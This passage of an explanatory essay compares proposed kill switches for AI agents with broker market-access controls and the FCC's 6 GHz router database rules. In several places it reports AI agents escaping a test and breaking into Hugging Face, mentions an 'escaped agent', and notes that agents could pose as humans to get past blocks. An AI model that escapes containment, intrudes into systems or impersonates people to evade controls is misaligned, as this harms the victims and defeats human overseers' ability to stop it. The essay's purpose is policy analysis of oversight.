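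Market-wide halts are more useful when many firms cause a problem together. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that the market access rule applies to all orders, whether a person or a computer produces them, so it already covers AI agents that trade shares. But a thousand agents could sell at once while each stayed within its broker's limits. FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, raised this danger in June 2026. Seers (2026) reports that the Bank is considering circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI threatens it.

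### Wi-Fi routers that ask permission

The 6 GHz radio band carries microwave links, which beam data between fixed points. In 2020 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) opened the band to Wi-Fi as well. A powerful router could interfere with a nearby microwave receiver, so the FCC requires powerful routers, but not low-power indoor ones, to consult a database before they transmit.

Under the current rules in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, a router sends the database its coordinates, antenna height, serial number and FCC equipment number. The database checks that the FCC has certified this type of equipment, identifies nearby microwave receivers and replies with a list of permitted frequencies and the maximum power for each.

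The router must check the database again at least once a day and whenever it moves. If it can't reach the database on a given day, it may keep transmitting until 11:59 p.m. the next day, and must then stop until it gets a new list. A router that last reached the database on Monday and failed to reach it all Tuesday would stop transmitting at the end of Wednesday, between two and three days after its last permission.

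Some companies wanted a 30-day interval, but the FCC's *Unlicensed Use of the 6 GHz Band* (2020) rejected this because the agency's licence records change daily and a new microwave link could start up near a router at any time. It allowed the extra day because an outage was unlikely to coincide with a new link in the same place. An extra day is reasonable for radio interference but would be far too slow for stopping AI agents like those that broke into Hugging Face.

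Other radio rules work much faster because the device applies them automatically. In parts of the 5 GHz band, a router that detects radar must leave the channel within ten seconds and stay off it for at least 30 minutes. Some newer mobile 6 GHz devices download a map of forbidden zones in advance and must change frequency or stop transmitting within one second of entering a zone.

Private companies operate the 6 GHz databases for five-year terms. The FCC allows several operators so that none has a monopoly, and requires them not to discriminate among devices. It can order them to refuse a particular router or type of router, or to shut down all the routers they control in an area. It also adjusts the rules over time. The FCC's *Request for Waiver of Section 15.407(l)(1) of the Commission's Rules* (2025) let two operators account for how much signal a building's walls absorb.

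Radio signals don't pass through the database, so the router has to enforce the control. Manufacturers can't get a router certified unless it requests permission from the database, stops transmitting without that permission and resists tampering. Someone who builds an illegal transmitter can ignore the system. Engineers have proposed controlling AI chips by withholding licence signals, which would depend on the hardware in the same way.

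### What AI traffic lacks

An exchange knows which broker sent each order, and the 6 GHz database has each router's serial number. Gateways could identify registered AI agents by checking their badges, but no broker or similar intermediary is responsible for an escaped agent.

The SEC's response to naked access suggests a partial remedy. The SEC made brokers control the orders they let through, rather than trying to vet every fast trader itself. A government could similarly make cloud companies responsible for the agents their customers run, which would give the companies a strong reason to find out who those customers are. This would cover rented machines, but not home computers or servers that an agent had broken into.

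Traders can't avoid their broker's limits by sending orders straight to the exchange, which accepts orders only from members. An AI agent that one website blocks, however, can try another or pose as a person. Payment networks are the nearest equivalent to an exchange for agents. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, proposes withdrawing agents' access to networks such as Visa and SWIFT as a "de facto 'kill switch'". It argues that enforcement needn't be perfect if the networks are centralised enough to hinder agents.

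The argument is reasonable for agents that have to buy things on a large scale. The post suggests a separate, restricted payment tier for agents, with measures such as compulsory registration, to keep people's payments free of these controls. But agents could still pose as human shoppers or do harm without spending money, as they could with card-network checks on AGTP purchases.

Trading and radio also have triggers that a machine can measure, such as the size of an order or the strength of a radar signal. Numerical limits make it easier to check the people who set them, too. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* describes a broker that set one price limit at 5 per cent when the exchange's guideline was 3 per cent. The broker had no reasonable explanation for the difference, and the exchange censured it.

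A regulator could measure some of what AI agents do, such as how much they spend or how many machines they rent. But the seriousness of the 2026 break-ins depended on whether the agents had permission. Scanning a company's network for weaknesses is a useful service if the company asked for it but may be the start of an attack if it didn't, and the traffic looks the same either way. A limit on the number of connections would interrupt busy, lawful agents and miss an intruder that works slowly.

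Frequent use keeps the existing switches working. Each 6 GHz router depends on its database every day, so its owner soon notices a fault. Brokers' filters routinely reject orders, and FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees American brokers, says periodic tests are the basis for the chief executive's yearly certificate. AI companies have also had some practice, through Italy's ChatGPT ban and the June export order, but no government is known to have practised cutting off AI agents across a whole network. A full rehearsal would interrupt lawful services, so officials would probably test only parts of the switch and find the remaining faults in an emergency.

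Restarting is also easy in both systems. A trader can resubmit a cancelled order in seconds, and a router resumes as soon as it has a new list. Even so, ESMA wants firms to have procedures for withdrawing orders gradually, because withdrawing them all at once could disturb the market. An AI agent may be halfway through a much longer job. If a switch stopped an agent that was moving a hospital's records to a new system, staff would have to work out which records it had moved before they could safely continue.

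The more expensive it is to restart a system, the more certain officials need to be before using a switch makes sense. If a false alarm costs *C* and stopping a real incident saves *L*, stopping is worthwhile when the chance that the incident is real exceeds *C* / (*C* + *L*). Suppose stopping a real incident saves $1 million. If a false alarm costs $1,000, a 0.1 per cent chance justifies stopping. If it costs $500,000, the chance has to be above 33 per cent, and by the time officials are that sure, much of the damage may already have happened.

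Regulators rarely have to trigger a shutdown themselves in either system. The SEC left brokers to stop faulty orders and punished Knight 14 months after the event. The FCC could order a shutdown of powerful 6 GHz routers across a city, but this would do little to help a government silence protesters, because indoor routers and mobile phones would still work. In June 2026, by contrast, the Commerce Department acted directly against Anthropic, without a published threshold. Officials have much more room for favouritism when they decide each case personally than when they set a limit for every company in advance.

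Leaving the switch to companies works well in trading partly because a broker that fails to stop a faulty program can lose its own money, as Knight did. When OpenAI's agents broke out of their test, Hugging Face suffered much of the harm. An AI company that delays a shutdown keeps its revenue while outsiders bear some of the damage, so it has less reason than a broker to stop early. Making AI companies pay for the harm their agents do would bring their incentives closer to a broker's, at least where victims can trace the agent to a company that can pay.
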